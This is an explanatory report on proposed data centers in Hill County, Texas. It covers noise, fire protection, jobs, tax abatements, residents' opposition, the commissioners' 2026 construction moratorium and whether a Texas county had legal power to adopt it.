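Data center noise comes mainly from cooling fans, and from generators if the facility makes its own power. It can continue all night, unlike noise from a highway or a factory with one shift.

Loudness is measured in decibels. An increase of 10 decibels means ten times as much sound energy, but most people hear it as about twice as loud. Nexus told the commissioners that it had surveyed the existing noise around its site and would design the campus to stay at or below 65 decibels, about the level of a normal conversation.

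A data center in the small city of Dowagiac, Michigan, shows how neighbors can react to noise in this range. The city limits noise to 65 decibels during the day and also has a stricter limit of 55. The city cited the site's owner, Hyperscale Data, for violations, according to Watershed Voice's *Hyperscale CEO breaks silence at contentious Dowagiac City Council meeting* (2026). A law firm has filed a class action for people living within a mile, alleging that the noise is lowering their home values.

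Nexus's promised maximum noise level equals Dowagiac's daytime limit but is 10 decibels above the lower limit. So Nexus could keep its promise and still sound about twice as loud as Dowagiac allows for part of the day.

Nexus also doesn't seem to have specified where it would measure the 65 decibels, and sound from a single source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If the campus produced 65 decibels at 1,000 feet from the equipment, it would be about 53 decibels at 4,000 feet and 45 at two miles, the distance Pauley had asked about. A level of 45 decibels is much quieter than conversation, but people could probably hear it on a still night in the country. Hills, trees and buildings would reduce the sound further, although they do less to block a low hum.

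The best-known case in Texas is a Bitcoin mine near Granbury, in Hood County. Its computers do calculations to earn cryptocurrency and, like those in a data center, need a lot of cooling. The Tribune reported that many of the residents who packed Hood County's 2026 meetings on data centers had been dealing with persistent noise from crypto mines the county had approved. They asked the commissioners not to repeat the mistake.

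A new data center may be quieter than the mines. Some mines cool their machines with banks of fans in the open air, while a data center's computers sit inside a solid building. But a campus with its own gas plant has a source of noise that a mine running on grid power doesn't.

The Hood County case also shows how little residents can do once the noise starts. Texas's disorderly conduct law presumes that noise is unreasonable only above 85 decibels, and only after an official has warned whoever is making it. That threshold is 20 decibels above the 65 that Nexus promised, or a hundred times the sound energy. People in one part of Hood County tried to form their own city to regulate noise and pollution, but they lost the election, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Hood County residents mobilize to rein in data centers*. Nexus's site lies outside Hubbard's city limits, so local government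 would have trouble enforcing the company's 65-decibel promise.

### Fire

Data centers use large batteries to keep running in the moments between a power failure and the start of the backup generators. These are often lithium-ion batteries, which can catch fire and are then hard to put out. Chris Lamb of the fire department in Bryan, Texas, explained in KXXV's *Data centers bring fire safety concerns to Central Texas* that one overheated cell sets off the next, a process called thermal runaway. The generators also need stored diesel. Nexus has applied to install backup generators, according to Data Center Map, and its plans also include gas lines and battery storage for the power plant.

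Large fires at data centers are rare, and the buildings normally have their own alarms and suppression systems. Lamb stressed that early detection can keep a fault from becoming a serious fire. But at Lake Mariner, a data center site in Somerset, New York, firefighters found heavy smoke in an old building with no functioning alarm or suppression system. None of the three hydrants they tried worked, so they used water from a tank, according to CNHI's *Lake Mariner fire exposed safety concerns*.

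The crew put that fire out quickly, and it wasn't among the computers. It is still relevant to Hill County because much of the site was under construction, as the Nexus campus will be for years.

Abbott's volunteer fire department has given the most detailed account of what it lacks. It has 20 volunteers for a town of about 470 people. KXXV reported that two data centers could be coming, one just behind the fire station. Addilee Strickland, the department's president, said a basic industrial fire takes 2,000 gallons of water a minute; the department's tanker holds 3,000 gallons.

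That tanker would be empty in 90 seconds, so the department would need 40 full tankers, one after another, to keep going for an hour. John Hanson, one of the volunteers, called that "physically impossible."

Strickland also said the department would need at least two ladder trucks. The nearest are in Hillsboro and West, a town to the south, and Abbott's station has no room for one. One of the department's trucks is about 25 years old, and some others are so old that parts are hard to find. The volunteers would also need training. In all, the department would need more than $1 million, and the developers had not told it whether they would contribute.

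These are the department's own estimates, and they assume that firefighters would have to bring all the water. A developer could greatly reduce the problem by building ponds, hydrants and pumps on site. Nexus's retention ponds might hold far more water than any fleet of tankers. But a battery fire can need cooling for many hours and can reignite after it seems to be out.

The funding gap is easier to confirm. The state gave Abbott's department about $265,000 for a large brush truck, which is for grass fires, according to Texas A&M Forest Service's *FY26 Funding Meeting 1 Funding Summary* (2026). Nine other departments in the county received between $10,000 and $35,000 each, according to The Lakelander's *Forest Service presents grants to Hill County VFDs* (2026). The nine grants totaled $220,000, less than a quarter of what Abbott says it needs.

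Two commissioners of a local emergency services district, which might have helped plan for this, resigned in June (Belefanti, 2026, *Hill County Commissioners take no action on data centers; ESD Commissioners resign*). Within days the district had too few board members to conduct business, which delayed decisions affecting the county's fire departments (Belefanti, 2026, *Hill County ESD1 lacks a quorum, delaying critical decisions*).

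A data center could also help pay for fire protection. Emergency services districts in Texas can tax property at up to 10 cents per $100 of value. At that rate, a $400 million building would bring in $400,000 a year, enough to cover Abbott's list in about three years. But the money would arrive only after the building was on the tax rolls, and only if the site was inside the district.

In a survey by a fire service research center, 68% of fire chiefs expected data centers to change how their departments plan, according to FireRescue1's *Report examines how fire chiefs are preparing for data center emergencies* (2026).

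### Jobs

Nexus told the commissioners that its campus would create around 2,500 construction jobs over several years, a large number for a county where about 11,300 people have jobs. Many of the workers will probably come from elsewhere, but they still spend money locally. By June 2026, construction crews were filling a pizza restaurant in Hubbard, and the extra business had created summer jobs there for recent graduates, according to B106's *Data Center Construction Boom Breathes New Life Into Local Eateries* (2026).

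Data centers provide far fewer permanent jobs than construction jobs. Nexus said some permanent positions would be highly technical and require people to move to Hubbard, and that local people could fill others, but accounts of the meeting don't include the number of permanent jobs. One data center plan in Hood County includes 2,000 construction workers at the peak and 220 permanent employees. Another project there came with a promise of 60 permanent jobs. If Nexus employed 220 people, that would be about 2% of current employment in Hill County.

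Some developers' claims are much larger and hard to believe. A lawsuit over two other projects in Hood County, which has 62,000 people, claimed that the projects would create 60,000 jobs.

Even a few hundred jobs would be many more than farming supports on the same amount of land. Agriculture supports about 2,740 jobs in Hill County, or between four and five for every 1,000 acres. At that rate, Nexus's 2,900 acres would support about 13. The campus will almost certainly employ more people than the farmland it replaces, even if its permanent workforce is far smaller than its construction workforce.

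### How a tax abatement works, and what happened to Nexus's

A county that wants to attract a project can offer it a tax abatement for up to ten years. The county first holds a public hearing and designates the site a reinvestment zone, which doesn't by itself reduce anyone's taxes. It can then negotiate an abatement agreement, which needs another public hearing and a vote.

Other Texas counties have been generous:

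- Milam County gave Riot, a company building a data center at Rockdale, a 75% abatement for ten years, according to KXXV's *Paving the way for progress*.
- Guadalupe County approved an abatement worth an estimated $500 million for a $14.5 billion project, according to The Real Deal's *Cloudburst secures tax breaks for Central Texas data center* (2026).
- Bosque County, next door to Hill County, was discussing whether to renegotiate a data center's abatement in November 2026, according to Belefanti (2026), in *Bosque County Commissioners discuss data center tax abatement*.

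If one of Nexus's $400 million buildings were appraised at its cost, every 10 cents of tax per $100 of value would bring the county $400,000 a year. With an abatement like Milam County's, it would bring $100,000.

Nexus wanted a version called a payment in lieu of taxes, in which a company makes agreed payments instead of its normal tax bill. Megan Claydon, a senior vice president at Nexus, said this would make the amounts predictable for both the company and the county for ten years. "It is not a free ride we are looking for," she told the town hall in November 2025. She said Nexus was asking only the county for a tax incentive.

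The commissioners created the reinvestment zone on February 10, 2026, and negotiated with Nexus in closed sessions. Several residents objected. Amy Teal argued that Nexus intended to build with or without an abatement, so the county would give up money for nothing while residents kept paying their taxes in full. Mashburn, who had also worked in wind and solar, said many renewable energy projects had received tax breaks they didn't need.

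On April 7, County Judge Shane Brassell announced that Nexus had withdrawn its request. The company gave the county no reason, and Brassell suggested that "our negotiation tactics" might have been the cause, according to The Lakelander's *Nexus pulls out of county tax abatement negotiations* (2026). The terms under negotiation never became public.

Teal was right about Nexus. The company kept building and later raised about $16 billion, so it didn't need the abatement. But this is only one case, and a developer that had not yet bought its land might well have gone to another county.

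But the county also lost its best chance to set conditions. Texas counties usually can't regulate a data center's cooling or noise, but they can ask for conditions on both in exchange for a tax break. Commissioners in Floyd County, in West Texas, planned to use an abatement to require air cooling at a proposed Amazon campus to protect groundwater, according to RFD-TV's *Texas County Uses Tax Incentives to Steer Data Center Development*. Holcomb told KXXV that Hill County had also wanted to reduce the effects on nearby communities while getting an economic benefit for taxpayers, and that he had "mixed emotions" about the withdrawal.

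Hill County will collect more tax from Nexus than it would have with an abatement, but it has less say over the campus. Whether that was a good trade depends on what Nexus offered, which only the people in the closed sessions know.

### Money for schools and roads

A data center can transform a rural tax base, as developers say. In Jack County, northwest of Fort Worth, the land for one project had an assessed value of $345,600, and the county expected the developer to add at least $600 million, according to Jacksboro Newspapers' *County to consider tax abatement for data center*. If Nexus builds all four planned buildings at $400 million each, they would be worth $1.6 billion, not counting the power plant or the computers. Every 10 cents of county tax per $100 of taxable value would then bring in $1.6 million a year.

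The county could spend that on roads, or lower its tax rate and still collect the same total. But the heavy trucks will come before the county can tax a completed building. Texas taxes property on its January 1 value, and Nexus doesn't expect to finish its first building until October 2027. The county will receive some tax on partly finished buildings, but the first bill for a completed one will be for 2028.

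The revenue may also shrink, because computers lose value quickly and a data center's equipment can be worth more than its buildings. At the May meeting, one resident predicted that data centers would be obsolete in ten years and asked, "And then what happens?" The buildings and the power plant will probably stay useful for longer than that, but the first set of chips may be obsolete sooner. The county's revenue will depend on whether the tenant keeps replacing the chips.

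Holcomb seems to have had this kind of problem in mind when he told KXXV that Nexus's withdrawal would significantly change the county's tax rates and that many of the variables were "completely unknown." If one taxpayer's property makes up much of the tax base and loses value, the county has to raise its rate on everyone else or spend less. The fixed payments Nexus wanted would have protected the county from some of that risk for ten years.

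Texas school districts can't grant this kind of abatement, so Nexus would have owed school taxes in full either way. But the local schools won't keep most of the money. When property values in a district rise, the state reduces its aid, and if the district becomes wealthy enough, it has to send some of its tax revenue to the state.

The main exception is the tax a district levies to repay bonds, which stays in the district. A data center could therefore make a new school building much cheaper for local homeowners but do little for teachers' salaries.

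## How residents organized and how the commissioners voted

The opposition seems to have begun with three men living near Abbott, who spoke on September 9, 2025, during the commissioners court's open forum, when residents can raise any subject. John Gerik, who feared that a data center would surround his seven acres on three sides, wanted developers to know that "we will not welcome them to Hill County," The Lakelander reported. He said the neighbors who weren't "paid millions" would be left with a divided community. Denton Tucker, who had lived east of Abbott with his family since 2018, called the proposal "a complete shock."

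John Blaha refused to sell his land. "In my own little way, I stopped them," he said. Refusing to sell was the only tactic that didn't depend on the county. It can work when a developer needs several adjoining parcels, but the developer can also build around a holdout, which Gerik feared.

The next dispute was over Nexus, the developer building near Hubbard. Attendees at its November 2025 town hall could not record it. At the county's public hearing on February 10, 2026, Amy Teal asked why, and wanted the court to wait until there had been a meeting that people could record. A Nexus representative said he didn't know who had asked for the recording ban and that the company was holding regular town halls, according to The Lakelander. Teal lived in Whitney, across the county from Hubbard, so concern about the project had spread beyond its neighbors.

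The commissioners still approved the reinvestment zone for Nexus that day. County Judge Shane Brassell reminded the audience that the court had limited power over private property. But it did have power over tax abatements, and opponents focused on those for the next two months.

### Earlier anger over solar and wind farms

Many of the opponents had already had a similar experience with solar and wind farms. Blaha told the court in September that residents used to hear that those projects "are coming whether we like it or not." He no longer believed it and said that "you can always do something."

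On February 24, Linda Polley urged the court to reconsider tax breaks for wind turbines, solar farms and data centers, The Lakelander reported. (She is apparently the same person KXXV calls Linda Pauley.) Her family had owned land in the county for generations, and she thought all three kinds of project could lower property values.

A resident told the commissioners on May 26 that county crews were repairing road damage that the company behind the wind project Hubbard Wind II should have fixed under its tax abatement agreement, according to The Lakelander's *Court hears moratorium feedback in regular session* (2026). The resident wanted the county to improve its oversight before it allowed more large projects. A speaker from Blum, in the north of the county, counted 11 battery storage facilities countywide and worried about fires.

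Victoria Cartagena had moved away from the Hubbard area because of wind turbines. Her new home was five miles from the site where Abbott Land Holdings wanted to build, according to KXXV's *RCM Hill to continue with lawsuit against Hill County*, which describes the project as a data center.

A solar farm is much quieter than a data center and needs very little water, so living near one is a poor guide to living near the other. The county's experience with construction traffic and tax abatements is more relevant. If the county had trouble making a wind company repair its roads, residents had reason to doubt that it could hold a much larger developer to its promises.

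Some commissioners had the same complaint about roads. In late April, Scotty Hawkins said heavy truck traffic from a wind farm, a solar farm and data center construction in his precinct made it hard to spread rock on nearby roads. Martin Lake agreed that the projects were tearing up county roads and pointed out that the companies also got a state sales tax break, according to The Lakelander's *Hill County commissioners act on data center concerns* (2026). Both men voted against the moratorium two weeks later.

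The moratorium's full title, quoted in RCM Hill's *Plaintiff's Original Complaint*, was the "Hill County, Texas, Green Energy and Data Center Moratorium." As the title indicates, the campaign against data centers was also partly directed at the green energy projects that came before them.

### The campaign against the Provident site

In April the dispute spread to Hillsboro, where Provident wanted to build on land owned by the city's economic development corporation (EDC). On April 16 an organization called Go Hillsboro hosted a public forum on data centers. The City of Hillsboro lists the speakers as an official from the governor's economic development office, a planner from the grid operator ERCOT, and the president of an engineering firm. None had an active project in the county. But the panel included no one from a community that already had a large data center, though residents most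 wanted to hear about that experience.

KXXV's *Residents attend Hill County data center meetings* describes two meetings that residents went to on Friday, April 24. They spoke to the commissioners about tax breaks, and a couple of hours later many of them told the EDC's board that they didn't want a data center in town. "Nobody is happy about it," one said. The board still extended Provident's contract by four months.

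Jennifer Isaacks told the board that any industry it brought in should be something "the Hillsboro people can work at." The city's own comparison supports her, with 50 to 80 permanent jobs at a typical large data center and 350 to 500 at a typical large factory. In the same comparison, the data center pays $24 million in property tax and the factory $3 million, so the city would be choosing between jobs and tax revenue.

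On April 30 someone started an online petition, *STOP THE BLUM DATA CENTER*, against a project that may be among the unidentified ones in Brassell's count of eight. Its main objection is that developed farmland would be "forever lost" to agriculture. Its other objections concern water, taxes, traffic, noise, property values and health risks from electromagnetic fields, though the health argument is much weaker than the rest. The petition had 1,048 signatures at last count, equal to almost 3% of the county's population, but people living elsewhere could also sign.

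No formal organization seems to have led the campaign. The Lakelander refers to a "grassroots movement" without naming a group or a leader, and the same few residents appear repeatedly in the reports. Residents campaigned mainly by attending public meetings in large numbers. The review checklist that the court adopted in June also began as a proposal from residents, according to The Lakelander's *County rescinds data center moratorium* (2026). Outside groups played little visible part before the vote. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen issued a statement supporting the county, *Data Center Developer Uses Courts to Bully Hill County*, but only after RCM Hill had sued.

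### The meeting of May 12

Commissioner Jim Holcomb proposed the moratorium. It is unclear who wrote the text or whether residents helped. Developers were still calling him late on the night before the vote.

Residents packed the courtroom on May 12 and lined the hallway outside. They spoke for nearly four hours, and the county broadcast the meeting online. Speakers worried about water, damage to roads and the environment, and fires in places served only by volunteer departments, The Lakelander reported. Several described what they would lose at home. One man who lived 1,100 feet from a proposed site near Blum could see the stars from his back porch and wondered whether he still could if the project went ahead, according to Lee.

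Lowell Williams, a third-generation rancher, opposed a data center across from his house. He told KXXV that someone had offered $56,000 an acre, apparently for the land across the road (*Hill County among the first in Texas to enact a temporary ban*). He said the noise, light and contamination would ruin his plans for his own property.

Tim Lyness proposed that developers pay for cleanup in advance, in case a company built a data center and then abandoned it. The county would hold the money and release it once the company had done the work, much as bonds protect the customer on a construction project. Unlike most of what the court heard that day, his proposal would have allowed data centers into the county on a condition.

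It's hard to know how well the crowd represented the county, since nobody seems to have polled residents. The court usually meets on Tuesdays at 8:30 a.m., when many people are at work, and one resident later asked it to hold important meetings after 5:30 p.m. But a national Gallup poll in March 2026 found that 71% of respondents wouldn't want to live near a data center, and 48% were strongly opposed, so it would not be surprising if most Hill County residents were opposed too.

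### The case for the projects

Representatives of several developers spoke at the meeting, according to both Lee and The Texas Tribune. They pleaded with the commissioners to reject the moratorium and said they wanted to be good neighbors. FOX 7 Austin's *North Texas county among first to attempt moratorium on data centers* reports that nobody spoke in favor of data centers, which may be true of residents.

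Pervez Siddique, chief development officer at Prime Power, which builds power plants for data centers, made the most detailed case on record against a moratorium. He said one planned data center would use as much water as five households and make as much noise as a home refrigerator. He warned that a moratorium would be "a real hit" to the county's economy and tax base, and described his side as "honest, hardworking people" trying to deliver electricity.

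Siddique's water figure could be right for a small site. Five households use about 1,500 gallons a day, based on the Tribune's figure. At the rate Sailfish has promised for its three Hood County projects, that would be enough for a data center of about 90 MW, far smaller than Nexus or Project Aquila. The comparison with a refrigerator means little without a distance, because any data center is that quiet from far enough away.

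The landowners who wanted to sell had more at stake than almost anyone else in the county, but none of them seems to have spoken at the meeting. RCM Hill had agreed to pay four of them more than $80 million for the Aquila site, an average of more than $20 million each. According to the company's complaint, the county's appraisal district valued most of that land at $7,100 an acre, and the company was paying about 14 times as much. Land often sells for more than its appraised value, but a farmer would probably not offer anything close to RCM Hill's price.

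For a family like that, a sale could pay off debts, fund a retirement or buy a much larger farm elsewhere. Their neighbors had not offered to cover the loss if the county blocked the sale. The sellers may have kept quiet because their contracts required confidentiality, or because they didn't want to face a room full of angry neighbors.

In Hillsboro, a group of private owners known as Y-35 had been marketing its land together with the EDC's since 2022, the clearest sign that some landowners wanted industry. When the first deal collapsed, the group's spokesperson, Gwynn Orr, looked for other buyers. The group had expected warehouses, and it is unclear whether its members wanted a data center or would only have accepted one.

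### How each member voted

The county attorney, David Holmes, told the court that it had no legal authority to pass the moratorium and would soon be in litigation if it did. "You're damned if you do and damned if you don't," he said. The members then split two to two, leaving Brassell to break the tie.

**Jim Holcomb (Precinct 1) voted for.** He said data center companies were arriving "faster than we can keep up with them" and called the moratorium a matter of public health and safety. He wanted the county to slow development and do studies before it was too late. He also knew the legal position was weak, and said at the meeting, "We're out over our skis here," according to RCM Hill's complaint. The company, which was suing him, had reason to choose his most damaging remarks, but it took them from a recording.

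**Larry Crumpton (Precinct 2) voted for the moratorium.** His reasons for the vote are not well documented. In late April he had questioned the main financial argument for the projects. He said large developments might lower residents' taxes, but the county's total revenue would stay the same, and it would eventually have to raise taxes gradually to pay for roads and other needs.

**Scotty Hawkins (Precinct 3) voted against the moratorium.** He said he also wanted to stop data centers, but he didn't believe the moratorium was legal. "I wanna do it the right way," he said. Holcomb answered that there was no right way because it was against the law, and Hawkins replied, "exactly." The moratorium would not have stopped the data center construction already under way in his precinct.

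Martin Lake (Precinct 4) voted against the moratorium, and it is unclear why. He had complained in April about roads and tax breaks, so he was probably not enthusiastic about data centers. Holmes's warning is the most obvious explanation for his vote.

County Judge Shane Brassell broke the tie by voting for the moratorium. He said he had struggled to weigh private property rights against his concerns about the county's future. Some residents apparently thought he had been helping to bring in data centers, and he wanted to correct that. "I do not want data centers in Hill County," he said, adding that he told any developer who contacted him the same thing. The complaint quotes him as saying "it's illegal" about the moratorium before he voted.

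The members disagreed mostly about the law. At least one of the two who voted no wanted the same result as the majority, and no member seems to have argued that the county should welcome the projects.

### What the majority wanted

The majority said they supported the moratorium mainly because the county needed time to study how data centers would affect roads, drainage, groundwater and emergency services, and because it wanted the state to write rules.

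Holcomb told the Tribune he hoped state leaders would see the vote "as a plea for help" and not as defiance. Two days after the vote, Brassell told Lee that his constituents were "literally begging for help right now" and that he had "no other mechanism but this." He had been more combative at the meeting, where he called the moratorium "a shot across the bow" and predicted that people in Austin, the state capital, were watching. He wanted the state either to regulate data centers itself or to give counties some power to do so. He thought rural counties that welcomed the projects could have them, but the state should "let Hill County do what it wants."

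The moratorium's 12-month length fits this purpose, since it would have lasted through most of the Legislature's next regular session, which was due to run from January 2027 to around the end of May. Many new Texas laws, however, don't take effect until late summer. Brassell told Lee he expected a lawsuit and hoped lawmakers would "take some heat off of us."

It is harder to believe that Brassell wanted a study. He had just said he didn't want data centers in the county at all, so it is unclear what findings could have changed his mind. Holcomb's position was more consistent with wanting a study. He had mixed feelings when Nexus gave up on a tax deal in April, and he publicly argued for the moratorium by pointing to gaps in regulation.

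Holcomb also said the moratorium was "in no way, shape or form" an attempt to impair anyone's property rights. That is a believable account of his motives, but the moratorium could have severely hurt a landowner who had a buyer. The owner could still farm the land or sell it, but a data center developer would have little reason to pay $100,000 an acre for land it couldn't build on. If the contract expired during the moratorium, the owner might never get such an offer again.

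### After the vote

Brassell said lawsuit threats began within 24 hours, which made it harder for him to believe the developers' promises to be good neighbors. Residents kept coming to meetings. On May 26, some thanked the commissioners, and one urged the court to reject all waiver requests until it had done more studies.

Other speakers objected to the agenda, which included a closed session between the commissioners and their attorney about possible litigation. They questioned whether the public notice was detailed enough under the Texas Open Meetings Act. The commissioners called off the session. RCM Hill sued the next day.

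On May 29 residents packed the courtroom again. One said that RCM Hill had invested 16 months and a million dollars, while "we have invested our lives," according to KXXV's *Shockwaves across the state*. Another offered to help pay for the fight, telling the commissioners that many residents didn't have much money, "but we can raise money if that's what it takes." RCM Hill was asking for $100 million, or about $2,500 for every person in the county.

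## What the moratorium prohibited, exempted and allowed

The order that the commissioners adopted on May 12 stopped companies from starting data center construction on unincorporated land in Hill County for up to 12 months, but let them ask for an exception. The Lakelander published the fullest summary of its terms. RCM Hill described several more in its *Plaintiff's Original Complaint*, where it had a strong incentive to make them sound arbitrary.

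### What companies could not build

The order halted new data centers of more than 1,000 square feet, large-scale battery storage, power generation projects and related infrastructure. The court's agenda described these as "certain large-scale industrial" construction activities. The order presumably covered wind and solar farms as well as gas plants, since its title included "Green Energy."

The order also covered power plants. Otherwise, a company could have spent the year building its own gas plant and started on the data center when the moratorium ended.

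The limit of 1,000 square feet is about half the floor area of an ordinary American house. The first Nexus building near Hubbard is planned at 491,000 square feet, so the limit exempted no commercial data center of the kind residents feared. But floor area is a poor guide to a data center's effects, and a limit in megawatts would have been closer to what people were worried about. Nexus's fourth building would use about 800 watts per square foot, based on its listed capacity. At that density, a building just under the limit could draw 0.8 MW, as much as roughly 800 homes.

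For batteries and power plants, it is unclear where the order drew the line between large and small.

The moratorium still allowed factories, warehouses and quarries, though they also bring heavy trucks. RCM Hill's complaint called this irrational, because data center developers alone would bear the burden of a pause meant to examine industrial development in general. The objection has some force, since a data center's trucks wear down roads in the same way as other trucks. But the county hadn't seen a rush of quarries, and a pause on all industry would have hurt many more businesses.

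The order mainly restricted the start of construction. Developers could apparently still buy land, commission studies, apply for state permits and ask ERCOT for power. One passage in the complaint describes the order more broadly, as a bar on the "commencement or continuation" of development, but that appears to conflict with the order's exemption for existing projects.

### The reasons it gave

In the order, the county justified the pause as a way to protect the public while officials studied how large projects affect roads, drainage, groundwater and emergency response. RCM Hill complained that the order stated these purposes "vaguely" and cited no law giving the county power to halt construction.

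The order's subjects mostly fit the county's limited powers. Hill County maintains roads and has some authority over drainage, floodplains and the division of land into lots. It has no general power over noise or how a building cools its equipment, so an order based on noise would have had even weaker legal support than one based on roads. Groundwater fits less well, because a separate district regulates local wells. Having these duties does not settle whether a county can stop construction.

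### How long it would last

The moratorium could have run until May 12, 2027. It would have ended sooner if the commissioners had adopted new infrastructure and public safety standards.

The condition largely let the commissioners decide when the moratorium would end, but it limited what residents could expect at that point. The county could adopt standards only on matters within its powers. It could plausibly have written better rules for road damage or drainage, and the moratorium would then have ended with no limit on noise and no rule about cooling, because those would have needed a new state law.

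### The waiver

Section 4 of the order let the commissioners court exempt a project. FOX 4 may have been referring to this power when it reported that the county could lift the pause "under specific circumstances."

RCM Hill's description suggests that an applicant had to show that its project complied with state and federal law and had procedures and measures to reduce harm. The court had to make certain findings before it could grant the waiver. The company objected that Section 4 didn't specify which laws or measures counted, what an application should contain, or how soon the court had to answer.

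Those are serious gaps, even allowing for who pointed them out. Developers have to obey state and federal law anyway, so that condition added little. The outcome would have depended almost entirely on what the commissioners thought of the proposed measures, and County Judge Shane Brassell had just said he didn't want data centers in the county. A developer could have spent a lot of money on an application without knowing what would satisfy the court.

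Although there was no formal procedure for applying, Abbott Land Holdings had a request on the court's agenda just over three weeks after the vote.

### Enforcement

Hill County had few ways to enforce the order. It issues no building permits, so it couldn't block construction by refusing one. Neither The Lakelander nor RCM Hill mentions a fine. The county could have withheld things that developers of large projects often want from it, such as a road-use agreement, or asked a judge to stop the work.

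RCM Hill said the county had stated that it intended to enforce the moratorium. There is no sign that the county had to stop anyone during the 23 days. Much of the order's practical effect came through lenders, tenants and the grid operator, which all had reasons to care whether a project could legally go ahead.

### How it applied to particular projects

| Case | Could construction go ahead? | Reason |
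|---|---|---|
| Nexus, near Hubbard | Yes | Already under construction |
| Provident, in north Hillsboro | Yes, as far as the county was concerned | Inside the city limits |
| Project Aquila | No | On unincorporated land, with construction not yet begun |
| Abbott Land Holdings | Only with a waiver | Asked for one, but the court never decided |
| A small server shed on a farm | Yes | Under 1,000 square feet |

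**Nexus** had one building already under way, which is the simplest case for the exemption, but three more buildings and a 1,600 MW gas plant were still to come. These could all go ahead if the exemption covered the whole project, but might have needed a waiver if it covered only structures that crews had already started.

The second building was probably safe on either reading. It is due in January 2028, and if it takes as long as the first, work on it would have begun around March 2026. The gas plant was less clearly safe because work on it may not have started by May, and the campus, which was designed to run on its own power, would have struggled to operate without it. The Lakelander reported that the moratorium would not affect data centers already under construction, and no official seems to have suggested that any part of Nexus was at risk.

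Provident's land was exempt because it was inside Hillsboro's city limits. The Texas Tribune placed the site "in north Hillsboro," and the city had zoned it for heavy industry. Texas cities can zone only land within their limits.

The exemption for cities also created a possible way around the moratorium. A developer with land beside Hillsboro could have asked the city to annex it, which would have taken it out of the unincorporated area. This would have avoided a county pause of at most a year, but it would have made the land permanently subject to city zoning. No company is known to have tried this.

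Project Aquila could not easily have used that route. Texas cities can generally annex land only in their extraterritorial jurisdiction, the area just outside the city limits, and Aquila's site was not in any city's area.

The moratorium clearly covered Aquila, since RCM Hill had contracts and studies but had not begun to build. It is less obvious why a pause in construction would have hurt the project so soon, because it was at such an early stage that the company might well have spent the next 12 months on preparations anyway.

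According to RCM Hill, the immediate problem was the waiver. ERCOT was about to run Batch Zero, its one-time joint study of large projects seeking grid power, which determines how much each may draw and when. To stay in the study, a developer had to attest that it held every discretionary approval its local government required, or that none was required. A discretionary approval is one that officials may grant or refuse on their own judgment. Hill County required none before May 12, but Section 4 created one, the waiver, and RCM Hill didn't have it. The company's next attestation was due on July 10, ten months before the moratorium would have expired.

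RCM Hill said the clause that softened the order for developers could also push Aquila out of Batch Zero. As the company described ERCOT's rule, a waiver granted before July 10 would have given it the approval it needed. RCM Hill apparently never applied for one. It argued that it didn't have to, since the county had no power to adopt the moratorium and therefore none to grant exceptions from it. The company also had a practical reason not to apply, because the project would then have depended on quick approval from a court whose presiding member had told developers to stay away.

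Abbott Land Holdings asked for a waiver, and its request shows what a decision might have involved. Addilee Strickland of Abbott's volunteer fire department told the commissioners on June 4 that the site was a mile and a quarter from the school and a mile from homes downtown, according to KXXV. It was a mile and a half from Interstate 35, and she expected a fire there to close the highway.

Her objection concerned emergency response, one of the subjects the county had promised to study. On May 26, a resident had asked the court to refuse all waivers until the studies were done. That would have been consistent with the order's purpose, but it would have made Section 4 useless for most of the year. The commissioners repealed the moratorium before they had to choose, and took no action on the request.

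The moratorium would usually have allowed a small server building on a farm. A 600-square-foot shed with a few computers to control irrigation pumps, for example, would have been under the size limit. The order also exempted agricultural operations, so a larger building might have qualified if its computers served the farm. A farmer who built a 1,500-square-foot barn and rented it to a Bitcoin miner would probably have needed a waiver.

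It is unclear whether the order's size limit applied to each structure or to a whole site. This matters because some miners fill shipping containers with computers and line them up in a field. A 40-foot container has about 320 square feet of floor, so each one is under the limit, but four together are over it.

### The study the county planned

The four subjects the county planned to study did not include noise or light, which Commissioner Jim Holcomb also listed as concerns in his email to FOX 4. It is unclear who would have done the work, what it would have cost or when it was due.

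On May 12, the commissioners supported hiring a county fire marshal, who could inspect and monitor large projects. Brassell said the county had already been considering the position and that the debate could speed up the hiring.

Two weeks later, at the May 26 meeting, residents were still asking whether the county had a fire or evacuation plan for battery storage sites and whether its hazard mitigation plan covered them, according to The Lakelander. A study of emergency response would have had to answer those questions first.

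The county does not appear to have completed any of the four studies before the repeal on June 4. Twenty-three days was far too short for serious work on groundwater, so the lack of studies doesn't show that the county never meant to do that work. By the repeal, the county had a way to review projects one at a time. The court adopted the residents' proposed checklist and voted to look for engineering firms to review heavy industrial projects at the developers' expense, The Lakelander reported. It postponed a decision on fire standards and was still working to hire the fire marshal.

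This moved much of the research from the county to the developers, who would have to supply studies of their own projects' effects on roads, groundwater and emergency services. That is cheaper for taxpayers, but a study of one site could easily miss combined effects. For example, three data centers could each take a tolerable amount of water from the same aquifer and together take too much. The countywide study would have been more likely to reveal such a problem.

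The checklist probably wouldn't have ended the moratorium under the order's terms. It requires developers to provide information such as their expected water use, but it doesn't limit that use. The postponed fire rules would have been closer to the "public safety standards" mentioned in the order.

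## Whether a Texas county may pause construction

According to RCM Hill, Hill County's order cited no law that let the county stop construction. The county very likely lacked the power to do so, although no court ruled on the question in this case. A narrower order might have had a better chance of being upheld.

The argument against the county has four steps:

1. A Texas county has only the powers that the state constitution or a statute gives it.
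2. A court will recognize an unwritten power only if the county can't do its job without it, and will resolve serious doubt against the county.
3. No statute expressly lets a county halt construction.
4. Hill County could carry out its legal duties without halting construction.

If all four steps are right, the moratorium was void from the day the commissioners adopted it. Lawyers call such an act ultra vires, meaning beyond the legal powers of those who took it. The first three steps are hard to dispute, so the county's best hope was to show that it needed a pause.

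### The limits on county power

Article V, section 18 of the Texas Constitution gives commissioners courts only those powers over "all county business" that the constitution and state laws confer. In Canales v. Laughlin (1948), which RCM Hill cites in its *Plaintiff's Original Complaint*, the Texas Supreme Court held that commissioners courts have no general authority over county business, only the powers the law specifically gives them.

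Home-rule cities, which have adopted their own charters, have a general power to make laws for public health, safety and welfare, known as the police power. They can use it unless state or federal law forbids them to. A county, by contrast, can act only if a law allows it, so Hill County could not defend the moratorium just by showing that it would protect people.

RCM Hill was suing the county, but this part of its argument isn't controversial. The state attorney general's office describes county powers the same way, and so does the policy group Texas Policy Research in *Is the State Sovereign?*, which discusses a similar proposal in Hood County.

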